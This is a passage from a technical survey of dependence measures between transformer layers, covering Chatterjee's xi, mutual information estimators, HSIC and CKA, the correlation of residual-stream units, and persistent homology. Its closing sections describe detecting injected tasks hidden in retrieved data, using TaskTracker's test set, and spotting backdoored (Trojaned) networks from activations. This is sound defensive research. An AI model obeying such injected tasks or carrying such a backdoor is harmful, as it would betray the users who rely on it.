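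The time needed to compute ξ grows only as n log n. For independent data without ties, ξ is approximately normal with standard deviation √(0.4/n), or 0.02 for 1,000 prompts, so testing for independence doesn't require shuffling the data. But *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2020) proves that this test needs stronger dependence than three older rank tests to detect certain departures from independence, and recommends the older tests for that purpose. *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* (Yin, 2026) proposes a refined version of ξ that controlled false positives better in simulations.

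### Estimating mutual information

For two continuous variables, mutual information can also be written as the average, over the joint distribution, of:

ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The ratio compares how common a pair of values is with how common it would be if x and y were independent. Mutual information is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It has no upper limit. The densities are unknown, so one has to estimate them from the prompts.

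**Binning** divides x and y into intervals and estimates mutual information from the share of prompts in each cell. Counting the prompts takes one pass through the data. If the intervals are too narrow, the estimate is meaningless. In the parabola example, giving each distinct value its own interval yields 1.05 nats, but so does every shuffled order of the data, because each x occurs only once and therefore determines its y. Larger samples still give biased estimates. For independent variables with b intervals each and n prompts, the estimate averages roughly (b − 1)²/(2n) nats, although the true value is zero. With 10 intervals and 1,000 prompts, this is 0.04 nats, the same as the mutual information between two jointly normal variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.28.

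**Kernel density estimation** places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. Fernando and Guitchounts used Gaussian bumps. Wide bumps blur the relation between the activations and lower the estimated dependence, while narrow bumps isolate each data point and raise it. The computation grows with the number of prompts times the number of locations where the density is evaluated. Fernando and Guitchounts's printed formula sums density terms without multiplying by the spacing between these locations. If their code does the same, the totals depend on the spacing and are not true values in nats.

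**Nearest-neighbour estimation** avoids a fixed width. In the usual version, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, one finds the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the gaps in x and in y as the distance. One then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is:

I = ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

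Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If x and y are strongly dependent, points close in x are also close in y, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. The method adapts to dense and sparse regions, but it assumes continuous values without ties and underestimates very strong dependence. With 1,000 prompts and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed about 6 nats. With a good search structure, the computation time for two single units grows roughly as n log n.

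### The Gaussian relation

If x and y have a joint normal distribution, the Pearson correlation fixes the mutual information:

I = −0.5 ln(1 − r²)

The formula gives 0.51 nats at r = 0.8 and 1.16 nats at r = 0.95. Mutual information rises steeply near r = 1, so a small change in a high correlation can appear as a large change in mutual information. Distance correlation and Chatterjee's coefficient also have exact values in this case, and the table shows how much the four measures differ for the same relation.

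| Pearson correlation | Mutual information (nats) | Distance correlation | Chatterjee's ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

A ξ of 0.42 is thus no sign of a weak or irregular relation.

The formula can also help isolate the non-linear part, but not on raw activations. If a unit takes only two values, equally often, and keeps them unchanged at the next layer, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinity, while the true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One can avoid this by first replacing each activation with the value that a normal variable would have at the same rank. This transformation makes each variable normal on its own, and because it is invertible, it leaves the mutual information unchanged. Among all joint distributions with these two normal variables and a given r, the joint normal one has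 the highest joint entropy and so the lowest mutual information. The formula is then a lower bound, and any mutual information above it comes from dependence that a straight line through the transformed values does not capture. The estimated excess has to be larger than the estimator's bias, which one can check by running the same estimator on simulated normal pairs with the same r and n.

### Neural estimators

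Density estimates become unreliable for vectors of thousands of numbers, so many newer methods train a neural network instead. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) divide these methods into two families. Generative estimators fit a model of the distributions and compute mutual information from it. Discriminative estimators train a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, which yields the density ratio in the definition of mutual information. Discriminative estimators are inaccurate when mutual information is high, because real and shuffled pairs are then so different that the network learns little about the size of the ratio. Theoretical work shows that estimators with no assumptions about the distribution need a sample that grows exponentially.

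Their own method is a compromise. It first trains one model to convert x into a multidimensional version of ranks, and another to do the same for y. The joint distribution of these ranks, called the vector copula, contains all the dependence between x and y. The method fits this copula with a mixture of simple Gaussian components, doubling their number until the fit to held-out data stops improving. A mixture of a few components needs little data, and adding more lets it describe complicated relations.

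For two single units, whose activations have ordinary ranks, this approach offers little advantage over nearest-neighbour methods. For whole layers, exact mutual information is uninformative because the layers are deterministic, and this approach cannot fix that. An estimate of mutual information between two 4,096-unit states from 1,000 prompts would mostly reflect the estimator's assumptions.

### Kernel measures and whole layers

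Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It resembles distance covariance but starts from similarities. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. Let K hold the scores between all pairs of prompts at one layer and L those at the other. With H as the matrix that does the centring, the estimate is:

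HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and sums the products. The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. The linear kernel, the dot product of two activation vectors, detects only linear dependence. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²) for two points at distance d, detects every kind of dependence given enough data. With a particular family of kernels, HSIC is equivalent to distance covariance. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, by Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, presents a test based on HSIC whose running time grows with the square of the sample size.

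HSIC has no fixed upper limit, and with a linear kernel it grows with the scale of the activations. Since hidden states get longer with depth, raw values at different layers are not comparable. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore divided it by its value for each layer with itself:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

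This is centered kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations. The squared distance correlation has the same form but uses the centered distance tables instead of the kernel tables.

For two single units, linear CKA equals r², so it is 0 for the parabola. RBF CKA, with σ set to the median distance in each variable, gives 0.22. For whole layers, linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit at one layer and every unit at the other. Rotating one layer's coordinates or renumbering its units does not change the score, so a high score does not show that unit 1,712 at layer 10 resembles unit 1,712 at layer 11.

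The older canonical correlation analysis gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed CKA without this property. They proved that any measure with it gives the same result for all layers that have at least as many units as there are examples and whose activations span the full space of examples. A study with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 units per layer is in that range. They also trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, while the variants of canonical correlation did so at most 15.1% of the time. The differences were much smaller with transformers, and all the measures did reasonably well.

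CKA has a small-sample bias, for the same reason as distance correlation. If two layers contain independent normal noise, with p units each and n prompts, their expected linear CKA is about p/(p + n), which is 0.80 for 4,096 units and 1,000 prompts. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can differ between layers and between sets of prompts. An unbiased version of HSIC is the better choice here. Even without this bias, estimates can need large samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used 10,000 images for linear CKA, which gave stable scores, and 30,000 for an RBF version with a narrow kernel, which gave scores that still varied slightly more.

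### Large units and outlying prompts in CKA

Linear CKA weights each direction of the hidden state by its variance, and these weights enter the formula as products. A few large units can therefore decide the score. Suppose one unit varies 20 times as much across prompts as each of the other 4,095. Its variance is 400 times theirs, and its squared variance 160,000 times. If this unit is identical at two layers and all the others are completely unrelated, linear CKA is 160,000 / 164,095, or 0.98, once sampling bias is removed. (A unit that is huge but constant has no effect, because centring removes it.)

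The reverse error also occurs, since changes in the smaller directions barely affect the score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that this is why CKA did poorly at tracking how well models handle unfamiliar data. *How Perturbations Propagate* describes a simple precaution, which is to rank the units by their variance on clean text and drop the top five from both the clean and the perturbed activations before computing CKA. Five is a judgment call, so it would be sensible to report results for several cut-offs.

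Outlying prompts cause a separate problem. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of hidden states and a copy in which part of the set had moved by a distance c in one direction. If a fraction ρ stays in place, then as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to:

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (|m|² / s) × √D

Here m is the mean of the states that stay in place, s is the average squared length of all the states, and D is an effective number of dimensions. After centring, moving one point away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it, so a single outlier corresponds to ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 examples, the first factor is then about 0.0001, and CKA can fall almost to zero even though 9,999 states are unchanged.

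One simulation sampled 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes, then shifted one cube as a block. Both linear CKA and RBF CKA with a wide kernel quickly fell below 0.2, although no distance within either cube had changed. Similarly, if an adversarial injection moved the hidden states of half the prompts by one common vector, CKA could fall drastically even though the change was a simple shift.

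Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to produce CKA scores of their choosing while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They made the grid of scores between its layers form a picture of a Christmas tree, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. A CKA score alone is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves, and Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

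### Testing millions of pairs

Pairing each unit in one layer of Llama 3 8B with each unit in another gives 4,096 × 4,096 pairs, or about 16.8 million. Even if all the pairs were independent, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 839,000 of them as dependent. With 1,000 prompts, the largest Pearson correlation among the pairs would be around 0.17 by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 3 × 10⁻⁹. A permutation test can reach this only with more than 300 million shuffles per pair. A method that needs less computation is to shuffle the prompts at one layer for all units together, compute all 16.8 million scores, and keep only the highest. After 999 such shuffles, a real score above 95% of these maxima is significant after correction for all the pairs. Each shuffle is practical even for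 distance correlation, because one can compute each unit's centred table once and then compare all pairs in a single large matrix multiplication. Researchers who can accept some false positives can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs they report.

Comparing only units with the same index leaves 4,096 tests. For neighbouring layers, we already know that almost every unit depends on its own earlier value because of the residual addition, so the size of the dependence matters more than its statistical significance. To find out whether an attack changes the dependence, one computes the measure separately for clean and poisoned prompts, takes the difference, and then shuffles the clean and poisoned labels to see how large a difference arises by chance.

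| Measure | Compares | Detects | Sample needs | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Two units | Linear relations | Low; chance values of about 1/√n | Shifts and positive rescaling |
| Spearman | Two units | Relations that only rise or only fall | Low; as for Pearson | Any increasing transformation of either unit |
| Distance correlation | Two units or two layers | Any dependence | Moderate for units; biased upwards in small samples and for wide layers | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
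| Chatterjee's ξ | Two units, in one direction | How nearly x determines y | Moderate; poor at finding weak dependence | Any increasing transformation of either unit |
| Mutual information, binned or kernel density | Two units | Any dependence that the bin or kernel width does not hide | High; many prompts per cell or bump | Invertible transformations in theory, but the estimates change |
| Mutual information, nearest neighbours | Two units or short vectors | Any dependence | Moderate; very high for near-exact relations | As above |
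| Mutual information, neural | Vectors | Any dependence that the network can model | Very high without strong assumptions | As above |
| HSIC, RBF kernel | Two units or two layers | Any dependence | Moderate for units; higher for layers | Shifts and rotations |
| Linear CKA | Two layers | Linear relations, mainly in high-variance directions | Thousands of prompts, or the unbiased version | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
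| RBF CKA | Two layers | Any dependence in principle | Higher than linear CKA for narrow kernels | As for linear CKA, if σ follows the median distance |

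## How single units correlate across layers on ordinary text

Judging whether an adversarial prompt changes the relation between layers requires a baseline from ordinary text. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this baseline for every unit of Llama 3.1 8B. They read the last token's hidden state at 64 points, separated by 63 steps that each cover either attention or an MLP. For each unit and step, they computed the Pearson correlation and mutual information between the unit's values before and after the step, across 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters.

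The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They were higher across attention steps than across MLP steps, so attention changed the units less. Activations also grew with depth, and most units kept their sign. Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity surprising because the residual stream should have no privileged basis, meaning that individual coordinates should have no special role.

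### Why a running sum gives high correlations

The continuity is less surprising given how a transformer computes its hidden state. If a unit has activation x at one reading, then at the next it has x + u, where u is whatever the attention or MLP step added. Suppose u is uncorrelated with x and varies k times as much across prompts. The correlation is then:

r = 1 / √(1 + k²)

A high correlation leaves room for quite large changes. At r = 0.8, k is 0.75, so the step can add something whose standard deviation is three-quarters of the unit's own. At r = 0.95, k is still about a third.

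Independent updates of the same size at every step are also enough to make the correlation rise with depth. The variance of the unit then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the correlation between readings l and l + 1 is √(l / (l + 1)). It starts at 0.71, passes 0.8 at the second step and reaches 0.99 at the last. An untrained model should behave roughly this way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that the outputs of all attention and MLP steps have the same expected norm at initialisation, because each step first normalises its input. In the trained Llama model, the steps grew longer with depth, especially in the last third, but the hidden state still became more similar from one reading to the next.

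Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) worked out the same baseline for whole layers in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers and condensed the results into one number, the effective depth. It equals the number of layers, L, if the layers are completely dissimilar, and 1 if they are all identical. For a sum of equally large, uncorrelated updates, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any L.

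They then measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages each, averaging the hidden state over tokens. Fifteen had an effective depth below the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B was 24% below, at about 1.5 compared with a baseline of 1.94 for 32 layers. The gap came largely from correlations between the updates of different layers, not from unequal update sizes or the initial state carried through the sum. Most of the similarity between layers thus follows from addition alone, so a low effective depth is not evidence that the layers do little. Training adds to the similarity by making the updates of different layers correlated.

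Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, returned to Llama 3.1 8B and computed the Jacobian of each layer. Each Jacobian is the identity matrix, which carries the old state forward, plus the Jacobian of the part the layer adds. The norm of the added part's Jacobian, divided by the norm of the whole Jacobian, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the model, so the identity matters more in later layers. The high ratio in the early layers is compatible with correlations above 0.8, because the ratio gives equal weight to every direction in which the state could change, while the correlations depend only on how real passages differ.

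The same study included a randomly initialised version of another model, OLMo 3 7B, and found that some of the group structure among correlated units existed before training. Fernando and Guitchounts now recommend this kind of untrained baseline for studies of activation graphs. They reported their 2025 correlations without one, so it is unclear how much training contributed to those correlations.

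### Falling mutual information

Mutual information fell sharply in the early layers, with the steepest drops at MLP steps, while the correlations were rising. According to Fernando and Guitchounts's forum post, *Transformer Dynamics: a neuro-inspired approach to MechInterp*, it then grew slowly across MLP steps and more erratically across attention steps. The puzzling mismatch between the two measures is therefore mainly in the first several steps.

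Their explanation is that early layers have complex non-linear relations and later layers tend to have simpler, linear ones. This is possible in principle, but for jointly normal activations, mutual information must rise with r. If it falls as r rises, either the early layers contain a lot of non-linear dependence that later disappears, or the estimate is wrong.

The first option requires much of the early dependence to be non-linear. Suppose we transform each unit's activations to a normal distribution by rank and find that r is 0.8 at an early step and 0.95 at a later one. The mutual information at the later step is then at least 1.16 nats. For mutual information to have fallen, it must have been more than 1.16 nats at the early step, where linear dependence accounts for 0.51. More than half of the early dependence would have to be non-linear, and considerably more than half if the drop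 was sharp.

The second option is at least as likely, because the printed formula leaves out the spacing between the points where it evaluates the densities, and densities shrink when activations spread out. If a fixed number of points covers the range of the data, multiplying both activations by s divides the printed sum by s² but leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

The running sum from above shows what this can do. All its dependence is linear if the updates are normally distributed, and its true mutual information rises at every step. The printed sum falls:

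| Step between readings | Correlation | True mutual information (nats) | Printed sum (first step = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 100 |
| 4 → 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 73 |
| 16 → 17 | 0.97 | 1.42 | 35 |
| 63 → 64 | 0.99 | 2.08 | 13 |

In real models, activations often grow faster than this near the start. If a unit's spread across prompts grew at the rate Li and colleagues found for the hidden state in Qwen2's early layers, the printed sum would fall by 43% per layer even if dependence did not change. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports even larger growth in GPT-2, where the average norm on random tokens increased 10.92-fold in the first layer and 109.8-fold by the last. The average over units would also depend mostly on the units with the smallest spread, since their densities are highest.

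The scale effect does not explain why the estimates rose slowly after the initial drop, since the printed sum should keep falling if activations keep growing. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

Fernando and Guitchounts also added a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero. This probably matters little, because at the centre of two normal distributions, p(x)p(y) is that small only if both activations have a standard deviation of about 40,000. The constant has more influence in the tails, but few prompts fall there.

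Another problem is that, at the first reading, all passages that end in the same token have identical activations, and Wikipedia passages often end in a full stop. A smooth density describes a few repeated values poorly, so this alone may make the first estimates of mutual information unreliable.

The simplest decisive check is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation at each reading and repeat the calculation. If the early drop disappears, it came from the changing scale. If it remains, the next step is to transform the activations by rank, apply a nearest-neighbour estimator and subtract the value the Gaussian formula gives for r. If their interpretation is right, this excess should be large in the first layers and shrink with depth. The calculation covers about 258,000 pairs of variables with 1,000 points each, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

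### Rotations in the activation-gradient plane

Fernando and Guitchounts also traced each unit's path through the layers by plotting its gradient against its activation, where the gradient is the rate at which the activation changes from one reading to the next. They counted the turns in each path by adding up its changes in direction and dividing by a full circle. The average unit made 10.74 turns over the 64 readings, but about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compared these paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating cycles that a system leaves after a small disturbance.

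The count probably results from how the plot is drawn. The point moves right when the gradient is positive, because the activation is rising, and left when it is negative. Any sequence that fluctuates therefore tends to circle clockwise, whatever produced it. A random walk with 64 readings also makes about 11 turns on average, if the gradient at each reading is half the difference between the next value and the previous one.

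The shuffled control cannot rule this out. If each activation keeps its original gradient when the order changes, any shuffled path is as likely as its reverse, which turns equally far the other way, so the average rotation is zero for any data. Random walks with realistic step sizes would be a better comparison. In a later conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts kept the claims about correlation and mutual information but dropped the rotations.

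Their 2026 study reports a different kind of rotation. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian come in complex pairs, which means that a layer rotates pairs of directions into each other as well as stretching them. This figure is also less informative than it looks, because a matrix of the same size with independent, normally distributed entries would have nearly 99%. A more informative result is that the Jacobians of the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are far from symmetric and those of the late layers are much closer to symmetric, since a symmetric matrix only stretches or shrinks along fixed, perpendicular directions.

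### Near-linear maps between layers

The Pearson correlation compares a unit only with itself. One can also ask how well all 4,096 units at one layer predict all the units at the next. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, did this for models of several families, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They centred the hidden states of the two layers, scaled each set to a total norm of one, and found the matrix A that best maps the first set X onto the second set Y:

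linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

The minimum is over all matrices A. The scores were close to 1 in every model, with a typical value of 0.99.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then subtracted the earlier hidden state from the later one, so that the matrix had to predict only what the layer added, and the scores dropped considerably. They attribute the high original scores partly to the small norm of these additions. If a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state, the linearity score is still 0.99 even when that vector is entirely unpredictable.

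The score is also unreliable when there are fewer examples than units. With 1,000 passages and 4,096 units, for example, some matrix normally fits perfectly whatever the layers do. And because the score adds up squared errors, a few units with large variance can dominate it. Averages over tokens also hide exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a small number of tokens had much larger errors than the rest, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that such rare non-linear responses strongly influence the model's behaviour. If this hypothesis is correct, it would matter for attacks that depend on a few unusual tokens.

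Many researchers still rely on the near-linearity of the full step. For example, *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites this result as grounds for modelling each layer-to-layer step as approximately linear. Recent measurements of the part each layer adds are much more mixed. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output, excluding the residual addition, and tested it on held-out tokens. In GPT-2, the share of variance explained ranged from 99.6% in the third layer to 22% in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its results varied across layers in a very different pattern. In the second layer, the linear map explained 45% of the variance in Pythia, compared with 95% in GPT-2.

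Whipp also added products of the inputs, in case the part the linear terms missed was a simple interaction between pairs of quantities. This usually improved the fit by less than 0.01. The non-linear part is evidently more complicated, so a test for quadratic terms alone could miss most of it. A high linear score may again reflect a few units, since one output coordinate in GPT-2 had about 100 times the median variance.

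The middle layers were the least linear in Whipp's GPT-2 measurements, whereas *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that individual middle-layer MLPs are nearly linear. Both results may hold for the models tested, since two models of the same size can differ considerably.

The finding most relevant to adversarial inputs is that linearity depends on the data. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fitted linear maps to the layers of Mistral 7B, and these explained 17% of the variance in the first layer and 93% in the last. When linear maps replaced several layers in sequence, the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over five replacements, partly because each replacement changed the activations that later layers received. A linear map fitted on ordinary text may fail in the same way on an adversarial prompt that produces unusual activations. Such a failure would be a useful warning sign, but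 the map would then be a poor model of how the prompt affects later layers.

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, let the map vary with the hidden state by fitting a separate simple map around each token. These local maps reproduced the direction of the layer's update almost exactly. Yoo then fed the local prediction into the rest of the model in place of the true state. The output changed more when the prediction error was larger, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part that the local maps miss, but larger errors of any kind would usually change the output more. Showing that this part is special would require comparing it with random errors of the same size.

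### Whether single units are special

A unit's correlation with itself across layers does not show that the unit is meaningful. If one rotates the hidden states at every layer in the same way, each new coordinate is still a running sum of the rotated updates, so it should also correlate strongly with itself from layer to layer. The continuity that Fernando and Guitchounts observed is therefore compatible with a residual stream that has no privileged basis. This is easy to test by applying one random rotation to all 64 readings and recomputing the correlations. Only a clear difference between the original units and the rotated coordinates would show that the original units are special in this respect.

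There is other evidence that individual units are special, though. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the activations at single tokens. Kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. In a basis without special coordinates, each feature is spread over many units, so the activations should look roughly normal. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

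They also ruled out two possible causes other than the training algorithm. The heavy tails remained after they removed the normalisation step's dependence on coordinates, and rotating a trained model's weights barely affected its performance, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. In a model with one shared rotation between the stream and all the layers, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers compute in, so the special coordinates come from the layers' computation.

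Such outlier units get the same weight as other units in an average of per-unit correlations, but they can dominate the cosine similarity between two hidden states.

Massive activations are a related phenomenon, but they occur at particular token positions. Most language models produce extremely large values at the first position, which often holds a beginning-of-text marker. Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm at this position in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the usual level. Because they averaged over tokens, this position could distort their results. When they excluded it, the gap between Llama's effective depth and the baseline rose from 24% to 41%, and Gemma 3 12B, the only model that had been above the baseline, fell below it. Fernando and Guitchounts avoided the problem by measuring activations only at the last token.

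Even in a model with special coordinates, a unit need not represent the same thing at every layer. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), several studies have found that the directions representing concepts rotate considerably between early and late layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) compared the directions a layer writes to most strongly with those the next layer is most sensitive to, and found about as little overlap as between random directions. A unit can therefore carry its value forward reliably while the concepts it contributes to and the layers that use it change.

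### Two studies with discrete variables

Mutual information between discrete variables can be estimated by counting, and the scale of the activations does not affect it. Mixture-of-experts models provide such variables because each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each.

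Each layer has 35,960 possible choices of experts, which would give an entropy of 15.1 bits if all were equally common. The estimated entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer. Choices in layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with each other. Those around layer 11 shared less with both the early and the late layers, which suggests that the routing criteria change in the middle of the model. The arbitrary numbering of experts in each layer does not affect these results, because mutual information does not depend on labels.

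The high values among the early layers of gpt-oss-20b do not confirm the pattern in Llama. They extend over seven layers, while Llama's drop within the first few steps, and they are based on the router's choice, which reflects the whole hidden state instead of one unit. The estimates are also biased upward, because two layers together have about 1.3 billion possible pairs of choices, too many for even 100 million tokens to cover, and sparse counts inflate mutual information. The bias is probably larger for layers with more varied choices. Nuriyev and Kulp use the values mainly for qualitative comparison.

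In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to compress a group of hidden states into a single discrete code from a fixed list, and a second network to reconstruct the hidden states from that code. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. By the data processing inequality, the true mutual information between the codes cannot exceed that between the hidden states, but it depends on the length of the list and on what the compression discards. They therefore compared values only within one experiment, as fractions of the highest value.

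One experiment used an 8-layer model trained on web text and divided the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It measured how much information the code for each block at each layer shared with the code for the final hidden state, which determines the next token. The values were highest for the last layers and the most recent block, though earlier layers and blocks remained informative. This rise towards the output does not contradict the early drop that Fernando and Guitchounts found, because they compared neighbouring readings.

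In this experiment, once the code for the last position was known, the other 15 positions in the most recent block added about 0.3 on the same scale, much less than the whole block shared with the final state. A study that records only the last token therefore captures most of what the block contributes to the next token, but misses some of it.

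## Comparing unit pairs in clean and adversarial prompts with persistent homology

On ordinary text, most units' activations change only modestly from one layer to the next. A hidden instruction that makes the model process a prompt differently may alter these changes for many units at once. To look for this effect, Fay and colleagues made a scatter plot for each prompt, in which each point shows one unit's activations at two layers. They described the shape of each plot with persistent homology, a method from topology, and compared prompts with and without an injected instruction. They call this their local analysis, to distinguish it from their global analysis of whole layers.

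The study appeared as a preprint, *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and as a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The preprint includes a detail about the scale of the activations that affects how to interpret the main result.

### How persistent homology works

Persistent homology starts from a set of points and a distance threshold that grows from zero. As the threshold grows, two rules build up a shape:

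1. Join two points with an edge once the threshold reaches the distance between them.
2. Fill in a triangle once all three of its edges exist.

This growing shape is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Persistent homology records the thresholds at which clusters and loops appear and disappear in it.

At the start, every point is its own cluster. When an edge joins two clusters, one of them ends, and the threshold at that moment is called its death. The 0-bar for that cluster runs from zero to this threshold. The last cluster contains all the points and never ends, so a plot of 4,096 units has one 0-bar per unit, and 4,095 of them end.

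A loop is born when edges close a ring around an area that triangles do not cover, and it dies when triangles cover that area. Its 1-bar runs from birth to death. Short 1-bars usually come from chance gaps between neighbouring points, while a long 1-bar indicates a large hole in the point cloud.

The list of all bars is the barcode. Different prompts produce different numbers of 1-bars, so comparisons need summary statistics. Fay and colleagues mainly use total persistence, the sum of the lengths of all bars of one kind. They also use the mean birth and death, and persistent entropy, which measures how evenly the bars share the total length. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each bar's share. A single loop gives 0, two equally long loops give 0.69, and two loops with shares of 90% and 10% give 0.33.

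Fay and colleagues chose persistent homology partly because it is provably robust to noise. If no point moves by more than δ, no birth or death shifts by more than 2δ, and only loops that last 4δ or less can appear or vanish. This guarantee covers each bar separately. Total persistence can add up many bars, so small shifts in the same direction can still change it considerably.

### Four units in a square

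Suppose a model has only four units, with activations 0, 1, 1 and 0 at one layer and 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the next. The four points are (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Pearson's r between the layers is 0.

When the threshold reaches 1, all four sides of the square appear and form a loop, and three of the 0-bars end. The diagonals appear when the threshold reaches their length, √2, or about 1.414. Any three corners then form a filled triangle, and these triangles cover the square, so the loop disappears. The barcode therefore has one 1-bar, from 1 to about 1.414, and the total 1-bar persistence is about 0.414.

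If each unit instead has the same activation at both layers, two points lie at (0,0) and two at (1,1), r is 1, and there is no loop at any threshold. Each layer still has two zeros and two ones, so the earlier loop depended entirely on how the values were paired.

A permutation control tests whether a difference between clean and poisoned prompts depends on matching each unit's activation at one layer with the same unit's activation at another. It keeps the activations at both layers but shuffles the unit indices, so that each activation at the first layer is paired with a random one at the second. If the difference remains after the shuffle, it comes from the distribution of activations within single layers rather than from the matching.

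The example also shows that a loop is not evidence of dependence. In the square, each combination of 0 and 1 occurs once, so a unit's first activation gives no information about its second, and the mutual information is zero. In the matched version, the first activation determines the second, and there is no loop. Distance correlation is zero only when the variables are independent, but total 1-bar persistence has no value that marks independence. It describes the shape of a cloud, and what that shape implies about dependence has to be worked out separately.

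Persistent homology can still detect differences that don't affect r. Suppose 4,096 points lie evenly along a circle, and another 4,096 fill a disc. Both have r = 0. The circle has one loop that lasts until the threshold reaches about 1.73 times the radius, while the disc has only short-lived loops in the gaps between points. Total persistence loses part of this distinction because it adds the lifetimes of all the loops, so one loop with a lifetime of 1.7 counts as much as 170 loops with lifetimes of 0.01.

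### Earlier topological studies of neurons

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) had already applied persistent homology to relations between neurons in *Characterizing the shape of activation space in deep neural networks*. They treated an image classifier as a graph and weighted its connections by how strongly a given image activated them. They concluded that adversarial images alter the dominant structures that the original image produces, rather than simply adding structures typical of the wrong class.

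*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng et al., 2021) compares networks instead of inputs. Zheng and colleagues used a correlation measure to study which neurons fire together, and found topological structures that distinguish Trojaned networks, which contain a backdoor, from clean ones. One of these structures was a shortcut between shallow and deep layers. They used this result to develop a competitive method for detecting backdoors.

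Their approach relies on neurons firing together, so it can relate any neuron to any other and could reveal a signal that a backdoor carries between them. Fay and colleagues' scatter plots pair each unit only with itself.

In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai and colleagues (2026) computed persistent homology from the attention maps of smaller language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Adversarial inputs changed both the loops and the voids (enclosed cavities in three or more dimensions). An attention map contains the weights that connect token positions, so this result is about how content moves between words, not how a unit's activations at two depths are related.

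### The TaskTracker prompts

Fay and colleagues took their prompts from the test set of TaskTracker, a defence that uses a model's activations to detect prompt injection. The test set has over 62,000 examples, each with the activations for one input. Every input combines a user's request with retrieved data, such as a web page or document, and in poisoned examples this data contains an injected task.

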